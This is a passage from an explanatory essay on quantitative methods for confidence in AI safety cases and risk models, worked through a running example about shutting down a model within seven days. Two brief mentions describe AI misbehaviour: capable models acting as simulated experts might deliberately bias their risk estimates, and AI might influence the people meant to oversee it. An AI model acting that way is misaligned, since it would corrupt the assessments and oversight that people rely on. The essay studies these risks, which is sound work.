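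The result is also hard to interpret. With k = 0, a claim with no evidence gets a confidence of 0, which as a probability would mean that the claim is certainly false. The 0.58 for the algorithm is therefore better read as an amount of support. To get a probability, the reviewer has to set k to the chance that the algorithm was correct before anyone looked at the tests or the proof. If that chance was 30%, the result is 0.70. Even then, noisy-OR does not let evidence count against a claim. If the expert finds a serious error in the proof, the formula removes the proof's support but does not lower the confidence any further.

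In practice, software may choose many of the weights. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that a case with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence would need up to 971 decisions for a Bayesian network of this kind. With default values for the routine steps, they estimate 480 decisions and 14 hours of work, although the hours are based on a guess at the minutes per decision.

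One default they consider divides the strength equally, so that each of n sub-claims gets 1/n. This is a bad default for noisy-AND because it treats a weight as a sub-claim's share of the argument, when the weight should measure how much the sub-claim's failure would reduce confidence in the parent. With three sub-claims and no leakage, the parent would keep a confidence of about 0.30 even if all three were false. With 20 hazards, losing control of one would lower confidence by only 5%, although the claim is that all 20 are under control. Nešić and colleagues tested their own method on a case with 20 hazards and removed the evidence for one of them. The lower limit on confidence fell from 0.56 to 0.057, which is much closer to how a reviewer ought to react.

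Readers disagree about weights too. Alothman, Zhian and Liaskos (2017), in *User Perception of Numeric Contribution Semantics for Goal Models*, showed 36 weighted goal diagrams to people recruited online and asked which of four scores was most appropriate for the top goal. Each score came from a different rule, and participants were not told the rules. Of the 56 people whose answers counted, 27 clearly favoured a rule that takes the smaller number from each pair of weight and score, then picks the largest of these. Another 13 favoured adding the weighted scores, and seven seemed to choose at random. People were more likely to add when the weights summed to 1. They had no calculator and about half a minute per diagram, so these were first impressions. But a board member glancing at a weighted safety case would probably be in much the same position.

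Log-odds give weights a clearer meaning. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The weight of a piece of evidence is then Good's measure, the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update the claim, the reviewer adds the weights:

new log-odds = old log-odds + sum of the weights

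Suppose (c) starts at 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0. The developer then passes a shutdown test, a result nine times as likely if (c) is true as if it is false. The weight is the base-10 logarithm of 9, about +0.95, and confidence rises to 90%. The developer later takes four days to withdraw another model, which is three times as likely if (c) is false as if it is true. That weight is about −0.48, and confidence falls to 75%.

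These weights have a natural sign and don't need a cap, because no finite weight can push a probability to 0 or 1. But they are set on the assumption that the evidence is genuine, so belief in the evidence still needs a separate number. If the reviewer is only 80% sure the test report is accurate, and an inaccurate report would leave (c) at 50%, confidence in (c) after the test should be 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 82%. Multiplying the weight by 0.8 instead gives 85%, which is too high.

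Log-odds weights don't suit a claim that needs all of its sub-claims to be true. If nobody can revise the safety case in time, faster detection may not make the seven-day claim any more likely, but a fixed weight for (a) would add the same amount to that claim's log-odds whether or not (b) was true. A sensible graph could use log-odds weights to connect the evidence to each of the three sub-claims, and noisy-AND to connect the sub-claims to the seven-day claim.

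### Counting evidence twice

Suppose two threat reports support claim (a), and each is fully believed and has a link strength of 0.5. Noisy-OR gives 0.75. If the second report turns out to have copied its data from the first, the right answer is 0.5, but the formula still gives 0.75. Adding log-odds weights has the same problem. The second report should be weighted by how much it adds once the reviewer knows the first, which is zero for a copy.

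A Bayesian network can account for a source shared by two reports if its author draws that source as a node that feeds both. Weighted graphs are better than trees in this respect because they have a place for the connection. Someone still has to notice the connection first, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that the list of possible connections is potentially endless. An author could include the supplier of each piece of test equipment, and then the suppliers of its components.

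### Arguments that go round in circles

Real influences often form loops. Good monitoring shows the developer which attacks to cover when revising the safety case, and a better safety case helps the monitoring team know what to look for. Neither GSN nor Bayesian networks allow loops.

Bipolar argumentation can allow loops, because software can find the scores by repeated updating, as *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) describes. But suppose the claims "our monitoring is good" and "our monitoring has missed no attacks" support each other, and both start at 0.5 with no evidence. Under DF-QuAD, both scores rise to 0.75, then 0.875, and eventually approach 1, so circular support alone has made the developer certain of both claims. Under quadratic energy, the scores settle at about 0.65, which is less absurd but still too high. Other loops never settle. If two claims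 with starting scores of 1 attack each other, and the software updates both at once, their DF-QuAD scores switch between 0 and 1 forever.

An author can remove a loop by splitting it over time, so that this month's monitoring influences next month's safety case, which influences later monitoring. This works in a Bayesian network too, but each extra month adds more influence strengths to estimate.

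### Different rules, different results

Researchers have not settled on one rule. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) names four existing rules for bipolar argumentation, among them DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, and its title announces another. The choice can matter more than the evidence. These are the results for the algorithm with the tests and the unchecked proof, with starting scores of zero and GRL scores divided by 100:

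| Rule | Now | Certain of the tests | Belief in the proof raised to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the largest weighted score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Noisy-OR or DF-QuAD | 0.58 | 0.585 | 0.92 |
| GRL addition | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.53 |

The current score ranges from 0.30 to 0.65 depending on the rule, and under GRL's rule the claim reaches the maximum even though nobody is certain of the proof. A board that required a score of 0.60 would accept the algorithm under one rule and reject it under the others. But under all four rules, the developer should have the proof checked before doing any more work on the tests.

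The ranking of claims can depend on the rule used to score them. With one supporter and one attacker, claim (c) scored 0.60 under DF-QuAD and 0.52 under quadratic energy. A second claim that starts at 0.55 and has no evidence stays at 0.55 under both rules, so it ranks below (c) under DF-QuAD but above it under quadratic energy. A developer who uses a weighted graph to decide what to investigate should therefore choose the rule before seeing the scores, then rescore the graph with a different rule to see whether the order changes.

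## How are scenarios carried through a model?

A weighted graph usually gives a claim one score to cover every circumstance. In scenario propagation, the analyst works out how likely the claim is in each of several possible situations:

1. Choose the uncertain factors, especially any that affect more than one part of the argument.
2. Fix a state for each factor, such as "the experienced staff have left".
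3. Calculate how likely the claim is in that situation.
4. Repeat for the other combinations of states.
5. Weight each result by the probability of its situation and add them up, or report the results separately.

### The seven-day claim under commercial pressure

Suppose the shared factor is commercial pressure, for instance because a shutdown would put a large contract at risk. A reviewer thinks there is a 25% chance of such pressure when a new kind of attack appears. Pressure could delay (b), because managers may be slow to sign a document stating that their product is no longer safe. It could delay (c) even more, because executives may refuse to give the order. The reviewer assumes that pressure does not affect detection or the warrant, and that the four statements are independent once the level of pressure is known.

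| | No pressure | Pressure | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the situation | 0.75 | 0.25 | – |
| (a) Detection within one day | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| (b) Revision within five days | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| (c) Shutdown within one day | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Warrant | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four true | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The bottom row comes from multiplying the four figures in each situation and then weighting the two products:

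- No pressure: 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83
- Pressure: 0.95 × 0.72 × 0.32 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21
- Overall: 0.75 × 0.83 + 0.25 × 0.21 ≈ 0.68

The four statements have the same averages that gave 0.65 under the product method. The new total is slightly higher because (b) and (c) now tend to be true together. A board that saw only the totals would think the new factor had hardly mattered.

But 0.68 is an average over two different situations. The claim is probably true when there is no pressure and probably false when there is. Pressure is present a quarter of the time, but in about 61% of the cases where the argument fails. The chance that (b) and (c) both fail is about 5%, compared with 2% if they were independent. The developer may also know which situation it is in. If it signed the contract last week, the relevant figure is 0.21.

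The split also helps the developer choose a remedy. Perfect detection would raise the overall figure only from 0.68 to 0.71. If the developer let its safety team shut the model down without asking executives, and this raised (c) under pressure from 0.32 to 0.96, the overall figure would be 0.78.

Weighting needs a probability for each situation, and the reviewer may have no good basis for the 25%. The total would be 0.77 if the true figure were 10% and 0.52 if it were 50%. When nobody can defend a figure, it is better to report 0.83 and 0.21 separately and say what would have to be true for each.

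Each extra yes-or-no factor doubles the number of situations, and many real factors, such as the number of attackers, have more than two possible values. Analysts therefore often use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for every factor at random, according to that value's probability, and calculates the outcome, then repeats this thousands of times. In 10,000 runs of the seven-day example, about 2,500 would have commercial pressure, and all four statements would be true in about 520 of those. More runs would reduce the random error in the total, but not any error in the reviewer's figures.

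### From causes to harm

A safety case starts from a claim and works back to the evidence that would justify believing it, while a risk model starts from a cause and works forward through the events that could follow, up to the harm.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as a combination of scenario building, which sets out the steps from a source of danger to actual harm, and risk estimation, which assesses how likely and how severe each path is. One technique, the event tree, starts with an event, such as the appearance of a new AI-enabled attack, and branches according to whether each safeguard works. Modellers can also build a fault tree, which starts with the harm and traces it back to the failures that could combine to cause it. A fault tree runs in the same direction as a safety case, but its links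 are causes rather than reasons for belief.

An event tree treats failure differently from the seven-day argument, though the two look a little alike because the argument's claims happen to be in chronological order. If detection takes three days, the safety case's argument fails, whereas an event tree follows that branch to its possible outcomes, from a model taken offline on day six to one still running three weeks later while the damage grows.

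Touzet and colleagues argue that people writing a safety case look for the minimum evidence needed to argue credibly that a system is safe, so they do not need to map every way it could fail. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warned that a convincing argument can hide failures that nobody has examined. Searching for defeaters reduces this danger, but the search starts from the claims already in the argument.

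### Modeling Transformative AI Risks

Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), a project that published its first results in 2021, was an early attempt to build a large model of AI risk. The team started from Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's 2019 map of disagreements about AI and expanded it into linked modules on subjects such as hardware progress, the speed of AI development and the success of alignment research. These fed into modules for different kinds of catastrophe. An arrow from one item to another meant that information about the first should change the probability of the second, whether or not the first caused the second.

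The map could show how one disagreement affects several others. For example, whether advanced AI pursues goals of its own affects whether it would try to improve itself, which affects how quickly its abilities might grow. The team planned to collect probabilities from experts, let users substitute their own, and run Monte Carlo simulations to estimate the chance of each catastrophe. Most of this quantitative work had not yet been done in 2021.

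The project's software demonstration did include numbers from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who had split the argument for an AI catastrophe into six premises. A later thesis chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, lists their probabilities in the MTAIR version as 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%. It gives the overall probability as about 5%, though the listed figures multiply to about 6%. The thesis proposes software to extract such models from written arguments, since Carlsmith spent months building his by hand.

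### Nine kinds of cyberattack

More recent work covers less ground but has produced results. In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a set of papers with outside researchers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to cyberattacks. Each scenario has four factors:

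expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers classified attacks by attacker, target and method, which gives 560 possible combinations. They kept nine, including phishing by amateurs, ransomware attacks on small companies and espionage by the most capable states. They favoured attacks that were realistic, had been common, and seemed likely to become easier with AI.

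They then divided each attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' objectives such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. An attack succeeds only if every step in the model succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the previous step worked.

The researchers next estimated each factor without AI, and then with AI of various abilities. They measured ability with test tasks from Cybench, which has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They asked experts, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to complete a certain step if its AI could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had used this approach for one step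 of one attack.

Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, gave estimates for the small-company ransomware scenario. For each question they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers and revised them. Each expert had to make 50 of these estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty. This was too slow to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, to simulate five experts.

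Murray and colleagues put each scenario into a Bayesian network that starts from the test scores. Once the analyst sets the scores, the software draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so a pessimist's high estimates stay in the same run.

The best AI of October 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, compared with no AI. The largest relative increase was for phishing by amateurs. AI that could solve all the test tasks raised expected damage further. Much stronger models existed by late 2026, so the October results were out of date, but the method lets analysts enter new test scores.

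The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, for which the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates. If the original range included a small chance of very high damage, cutting off the high end lowers the average even if AI makes no difference to attackers. Part of the apparent fall may therefore come from the estimation method.

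In the one scenario with both kinds of expert, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger rise in total damage, in some cases more than ten times larger. A few extremely damaging outcomes pulled their average above the middle half of the results, so, as in the seven-day example, the average was quite different from a typical outcome.

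### Dividing the change between the factors

Once a model shows that risk has risen, a developer will want to know why. Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total fairly among the things that produced it. When the factors multiply together, the calculation is simple:

share of a factor = log(its new value / its old value) / sum of the sizes of all these logarithms

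In the seven-day example, moving from no pressure to pressure multiplies the probability of (b) by 0.75 and that of (c) by about 0.33. Together these changes cut the overall probability to a quarter, from 0.83 to 0.21. On a log scale, (b) accounts for about 21% of the fall and (c) for about 79%, so the developer should work on the shutdown decision before the revision process.

The main cause of the increase differed across the cyber scenarios. In some, AI mostly attracted more attackers, and in others it mostly made attacks more successful or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, and the simulated experts gave reasons for this such as a greater risk of being caught.

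These shares don't measure how accurate the estimates are. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but think the figures can help set priorities, such as which attack steps defenders should work on first.

### Risk models as evidence in safety cases

Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases should draw on risk models but can't replace them. If a safety case includes the claim that the developer has identified and estimated all the key hazards, a list of scenarios with their probabilities and damage would be evidence for it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, take the same view after a workshop with 22 experts. In their account, the risk model supplies the estimates and the safety case organises them into an argument about whether to deploy the system.

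The developer could cite the commercial-pressure calculation as evidence for a claim that the probability of meeting the seven-day limit is at least 0.65. The safety case would need side-claims that the reviewer's figures are sound and that no other important factor affects several stages at once. A reader who doubted these side-claims would have less confidence in the main claim, although the calculation would still give 0.68.

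This arrangement makes sense because the two formats have different weaknesses. A risk model can show what happens when several things go wrong together, which a tree of claims handles badly. A safety case lets the reader question the model's assumptions, which are easy to overlook once a computer has combined them into a single figure.

Some of the claimed advantages of risk models are less convincing. Touzet and colleagues criticise safety cases for relying on substitution, the CAE step from one claim to a similar one. But the SaferAI models also rely on substitution, because they use scores on test tasks as a proxy for how much AI helps real attackers.

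The researchers also disagree about whether risk models avoid the problem of multiplying many uncertain claims. Touzet and colleagues say that any model made of separate factors has the same problem. Murray and colleagues concede that it partly applies to their model, but believe that ranges and Monte Carlo simulation still allow top-level claims with high confidence. High confidence is possible if the claim is broad enough, but the claim may then be too broad to use. An analyst may be 90% sure that yearly damage will be between $10 million and $10 billion, but a board with a $1 billion limit can't tell from that range whether the damage will exceed it.

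### Missing scenarios

The most serious objection is that nobody can model every scenario. If the chosen scenarios cover only part of the risk, the estimated total will be too low. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that many current methods may in effect give only a minimum estimate of the risk. A minimum is enough for comparing safeguards, but a safety case has to show that the risk is not too high.

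This is a particular difficulty for the seven-day claim, which concerns new kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues say that completely new AI-enabled attacks would need a different approach from theirs. Their method starts from how often an attack happens without AI and estimates how much AI changes that. If the attack has never happened, the starting figure is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero.

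A long list of scenarios can also miss dangers that arise from interactions. The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, named after Leveson's book, argues that disasters develop from weaknesses in many connected systems, including management and regulation, and never from a single root cause. AI could weaken those systems further, for example by influencing the people meant to oversee it. In the seven-day example, a costly shutdown this year might make executives less willing to order one next year, an effect that a model of a single attack would leave out.

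Jackson and colleagues suggest adding time steps and defenders' responses to the models, but these additions require many more estimates. They also suggest updating a model after any important change, such as the release of a much more capable AI system. Updating would help much more with known dangers that are growing than with dangers that nobody has listed.

### False precision and doubtful inputs

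A more detailed model isn't always more accurate. Murray and colleagues point out that experts who estimate the chance of breaking into a network can draw on experience of many methods. If the modeller divides the question into narrow steps, the experts have to follow one path, and the model leaves out the others. Experts may also imagine different versions of each step, so the combined result may not describe any real attack. But narrow questions are easier to answer, and they show which steps matter. The researchers stop dividing a step once an expert can estimate it and it captures the ways AI could help.

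Most current models also treat their estimates as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose there are equal chances of one attack or ten, and equal chances that each attack will cost $1 million or $10 million. If the number of attacks and the cost per attack are independent, the expected damage is about $30 million. If the high values always occur together, it is about $50 million. But a model with ten estimates has 45 pairs that might be related, and guesses about all those relationships could introduce more error than they remove.

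The estimates are also open to doubt. One expert in the ransomware study gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently by ignoring the starting value. Simulated experts add another problem, because the language models making the estimates are similar to the systems being assessed. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models might deliberately give biased answers.

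In one test of expert review, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the explanations for those three. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that expert review can catch large errors, but the test involved only one person and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

Supporters of these models reply that explicit numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people who disagree about whether a risk is "significant" may not know why, but a model might show that they differ only on how many criminals would try the attack. The modeller can also vary each estimate to see whether it affects the result. Explicit numbers make a model easier to correct, but they don't show that its predictions are accurate. Because there are no past catastrophes to check the predictions against, Jackson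 and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model, for example by comparing its estimates with experiments on how much AI helps novice hackers.

They also recommend building several models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the total damage but the same safeguard helps most in all of them, a developer can reasonably choose that safeguard. Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they share data or leave out the same scenarios. It is also not enough to show that risk is below a threshold, because the true risk could be higher than every model's estimate.

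## What do best-case and worst-case bounds add?

A bound is the lowest or highest value that a probability can take, given what the analyst knows. If even the worst value is acceptable, the developer doesn't need to find the true one. But people use "worst case" for three different things:

- the worst scenario that the analyst considered
- the worst way in which several claims could depend on one another
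- the worst set of beliefs consistent with what an expert is willing to state

Engineers often design for the worst case. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a nuclear plant's "design basis" is the set of worst environmental challenges it must withstand. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including aviation and finance, combine fixed requirements for unacceptable events with estimates of probability.

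A worst-case scenario limits the risk only if nothing worse can happen. For example, the tsunami that hit the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 was far higher than its designers had allowed for. In the seven-day argument, the worst scenario so far is commercial pressure, but an attack while half the security team was on holiday could be worse. The other two kinds of worst case are mathematical limits, which hold without a list of scenarios as long as their inputs are right.

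### Unknown dependence between claims

In 1935 the mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved how far a combined probability can vary when nobody knows how the separate events are related. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, apply the result to risk assessment. For claims with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all are true) ≤ min pᵢ

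max pᵢ ≤ P(at least one is true) ≤ min(1, Σpᵢ)

The seven-day argument has confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95. Its first lower limit is the sum-of-doubts figure, 0.60, and its upper limit is the lowest of the four confidences, 0.80.

If 100 new attacks matched the reviewer's figures exactly, detection would be late in 5, the revision in 10 and the shutdown in 20, and time would be lost between steps in 5. If no attack involved more than one of these failures, 40 attacks would involve a failure and all four statements would hold in the other 60. If all the other failures occurred in the 20 attacks with a late shutdown, the statements would hold in 80.

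The range narrows if the reviewer knows something about how the claims depend on each other. Suppose a failure at one stage can only make failures at the others more likely, which is plausible if the same team handles all of them. The lower limit then rises to 0.65, the figure for independent claims.

The figure of 0.21 under commercial pressure can be below this whole range because the range applies to the average over all situations. With the figures for commercial pressure, the same formula gives a range from 0 to 0.32. So under pressure the argument will probably fail, however the four statements are related.

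The second formula applies when one sound line of evidence is enough. If an unannounced drill and the record of a real shutdown each justify 90% confidence that engineers can take the model offline, together they justify between 90% and 100%. The usual figure of 99% requires the two lines of evidence to be independent. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, consider independence unlikely in practice. In theory, a second argument designed to avoid the weaknesses of the first could raise confidence above 99%. But a reviewer who knows nothing about how the two are related can count on only 90%, the same as for one alone.

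Bloomfield and Littlewood also show why more evidence of the same kind has a limited effect. A system that handles 4,603 test demands without failing gives 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided the tests represent real use. If the assessor is only 99% sure that they do, doubt about the claim could rise from 1% to about 2%. More tests would reduce the original 1% but not the 1% added by doubt about whether the tests represent real use.

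A bound can also show which assumption about dependence matters. Ferson and colleagues analyse a pump that could burst a pressure tank. The tank bursts if it is faulty, if the relay that controls the motor fails, or if the pressure switch and the emergency shut-off both fail. If the components fail independently, the chance of a burst is about 35 in a million each time the system is used. With no assumption about dependence, it is between 30 and 140 in a million.

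Nearly all of that width comes from not knowing whether the pressure switch and the shut-off tend to fail together. Once the analyst specifies a weak correlation between them and a few other facts about the system, the range shrinks to almost exactly 35 in a million. An analyst with extra time should therefore use it to study those two parts.

### Belief and plausibility

Fréchet's formulas start from a probability for each claim, which the reviewer may not have. Dempster–Shafer theory instead divides each claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, as the method of Herd and colleagues does. A claim's "plausibility" is its belief plus the uncertainty, and the width of the range from belief to plausibility measures the reviewer's ignorance.

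Guiochet and colleagues give the example of an indicator light. The evidence puts a weight of 0.2 on the light being on and 0.5 on its being off, and the remaining 0.3 is not assigned to either. The belief that it is on is 0.2 and the plausibility is 0.5. In their method for safety cases, however, they assume there is no evidence against any claim at the bottom of the argument. The plausibility of those claims is then always 1, so only the belief is informative.

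Dempster's rule combines sources that are independent. Suppose that a shutdown test puts 0.6 on claim (c), shutdown within one day, and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. The record of a slow withdrawal puts 0.5 against (c) and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. The rule multiplies each weight from one source by each weight from the other:

- for (c): 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- against (c): 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20
- uncommitted: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20
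- contradictory: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

The rule discards the contradictory part and divides each of the other parts by their total, 0.70. This gives (c) a belief of 0.43 and a plausibility of 0.71. A reader who sees only those two numbers can't tell that the sources disagreed.

When sources disagree strongly, the rule can give absurd results, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out. Suppose two investigators are trying to explain a failed shutdown that had a single cause. One puts 0.99 on hesitant executives and 0.01 on a software fault. The other puts 0.99 on absent engineers and 0.01 on a software fault. The software fault is the only explanation both allow, so the rule discards everything else and gives the fault a belief of 1, although both investigators thought it very unlikely. Anyone who uses the rule should therefore report how much weight it discarded and, when that is most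 of the total, find out why the sources disagree before combining them.

### What an expert is willing to state

The last kind of worst case starts from an expert who will make only limited claims. Before Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, its builders wanted to claim that the software in the main protection system would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. The regulators accepted one failure in 1,000 demands, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger claim than before.

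At one stage, people seem to have reasoned that because they were fairly confident in a failure probability of one in 10,000, one in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as true. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, worked out when such reasoning is valid. Their method is now known as conservative Bayesian inference.

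Suppose the expert has confidence 1 − x that the probability of failure on each demand is at most y, and will say nothing more. The worst beliefs that fit this statement put all of the 1 − x at exactly y, and all of the x on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then:

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

If an expert is 99% confident that a system fails at most once per 10,000 demands, the worst-case probability of failure per demand is 0.0101, or about 1 in 100. To guarantee 1 in 1,000, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in the same claim. The worst-case probability can never be lower than the expert's doubt x, however small the claimed failure rate y is.

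A few successful tests help a great deal, because a system that always fails would have failed the first one. Bishop and colleagues recalculate the worst case after each run of successes. These are some of their results, rounded, for an expert who starts with 90% or 99% confidence in one failure per 2,000 demands:

| Successful tests | Worst case from 90% confidence | Worst case from 99% confidence |
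|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 95 |
| 10 | 1 in 240 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 2,000 |

A developer could apply this to its shutdown procedure by counting each shutdown order as a demand and each delay of more than a day as a failure. Ten successful drills would be well worth the effort, but the calculation requires that the drills resemble real emergencies and include the executives' decision to give the order.

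Without further assumptions, the guarantee never gets better than the expert's original one in 2,000, because the expert hasn't ruled out that this is the true rate. It can improve if the expert also gives some probability that the system has no faults. Assigning such a probability may be reasonable for a simple, formally verified program, but it is hard to imagine anyone defending it for a company's decision process.

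The worst case also depends on the question. In the Sizewell-style example, the worst case is a 1% chance that the system always fails and a 99% chance that it rarely fails, which gives a 98% chance of handling 100 demands without failure. Treating 1 in 100 as a known failure rate would suggest only a 36% chance.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a 2020 paper on autonomous vehicles, warns against taking the beliefs that give the worst answer to one question and using them to answer another. Other beliefs may give a worse answer to the new question, so any error will be optimistic.

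### The price of caution

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how much extra testing this caution requires. To be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands, an assessor who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely needs 4,602 tests without a failure. An assessor who gives probabilities for only three broad ranges of failure rate, and then assumes the worst within each, needs 46,861.

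The difference is starker after a failure. In that example, the middle range ends at one failure in 10,000 demands, and after one failed test the cautious assessor needs 52,320 tests in total. If the range ended at one in 1,000, no number of later successes would be enough, because the assessor would have said nothing to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, and a program with that rate has only a 95.5% chance of handling 46 demands without failure. Salako and Muhammad respond to the charge of excessive caution by saying that the result reflects how little the assessor could state. That is fair, but a developer who can hold perhaps a dozen shutdown drills a year will need either stronger initial evidence or a more modest target.

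As in the earlier example of a one-in-ten-million claim, most of the risk can come from the chance that the claim is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, add a limit on how high the risk could be in that case. For example, an assessor might be 99% sure that an aircraft's chance of a catastrophic failure per flight is at most one in a billion, and certain that it is no worse than one in 1,000. Allowing for the 1% doubt, the overall chance of a catastrophic failure per flight is then at most about one in 100,000.

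Lowering it requires reducing the 1% doubt or improving the fallback figure of one in 1,000. An AI developer could improve the fallback figure by limiting how many people can use a new model, so that a wrong safety claim does less damage. The 1% may also be too low. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) describes the expensive analyses behind such claims as "so often wrong", and the 2024 paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example.

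A bound doesn't protect against overconfident figures like these. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a study which found that physicists measuring constants such as the speed of light overstated their accuracy for more than a century, even though scientists around the world were checking one another's work. If a reviewer's 80% for (c) should be 50%, the lower limit for the seven-day argument falls from 0.60 to 0.30.

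### Deciding with a range

A range settles a decision when all of it is on one side of the board's threshold. The range for the seven-day argument is 0.60 to 0.80, so the argument passes if the board requires at least 0.55 and fails if it requires 0.85. In either case, nobody needs to argue about dependence. If the board requires 0.70, the range doesn't settle the decision.

For large arguments, the range is often too wide to support a conclusion, as with the hundred claims at 99% each. Ferson and colleagues quote a warning against avoiding wide ranges by assuming independence "in order to obtain a unique value at the end". They advise the analyst to justify a narrower range with evidence about the separate probabilities or about how the events are related.

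If the board has to decide anyway, it needs a rule. Salako and Muhammad describe their approach as a case of "Γ-maximin", the rule of choosing the option whose worst expected result is best. Under this rule, the board would accept a system only if the lower limit meets the threshold.

Other rules can favour a different option. Suppose a committee-approved shutdown has a 0.60 to 0.80 chance of meeting the seven-day limit, and an automatic one has a 0.55 to 0.95 chance. Maximin favours the committee because its worst case is better (0.60 against 0.55). Comparing the best cases or the midpoints favours the automatic shutdown. So does minimax regret, which minimises the most that the board could lose by choosing wrongly. The board could lose up to 0.35 by choosing the committee (0.95 − 0.60), but only 0.25 by choosing the automatic shutdown (0.80 − 0.55).

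Maximin seems the best of these rules for deciding whether to release a model that might do irreversible harm, provided that waiting does fairly little harm. It is less convincing when withholding the model is also dangerous, for instance when the model would help defenders fix security flaws. In such cases the rest of each range matters too, and maximin ignores everything except the worst end.

One option can be clearly better than another even when their ranges overlap. If extra staff training would add 0.05 to the chance of success whatever the dependence between the claims, the range moves from 0.60–0.80 to 0.65–0.85. The board should compare the options under the same assumptions and not just look at the ends of the ranges.

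### Too much pessimism and too much reassurance

Analysts who are unsure of several figures often choose a cautious value for each, and the overestimates compound when the figures are multiplied. In a cyber risk model that multiplies four factors, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, doubling each one as a precaution makes the estimated damage 16 times as high.

Whether using cautious values for all four factors is excessive depends on how the factors are related. If each value has a 10% chance of being too low and the factors are independent, the chance that all four are too low is one in 10,000. If the factors rise and fall together, that chance could be one in ten. A reader who sees only the final figure can't tell which case applies, so it is better to use best estimates with their ranges throughout and add one explicit safety margin at the end.

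Discarding earlier test results and starting the count again after fixing a fault is less cautious than it looks. Salako and Muhammad cite a proof that it is more cautious to keep the failure on record and assume that the fix changed nothing. If the failure came on the 100th test, an assessor who initially considered all failure rates equally likely would need 4,602 more successes after starting again, but 9,129 if the failure stayed on record.

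A best case can justify rejecting a system, but not approving one. A system that misses the threshold under the most favourable assumptions will also miss it under less favourable ones. If a developer writes that confidence in the seven-day argument is "up to 80%", the 80% holds only if every other failure coincides with a late shutdown. The 99% figure for two lines of evidence is also a favourable case, though it is harder to recognise as one because independence looks like a neutral assumption. Without independence, the doubt could be ten times as large.

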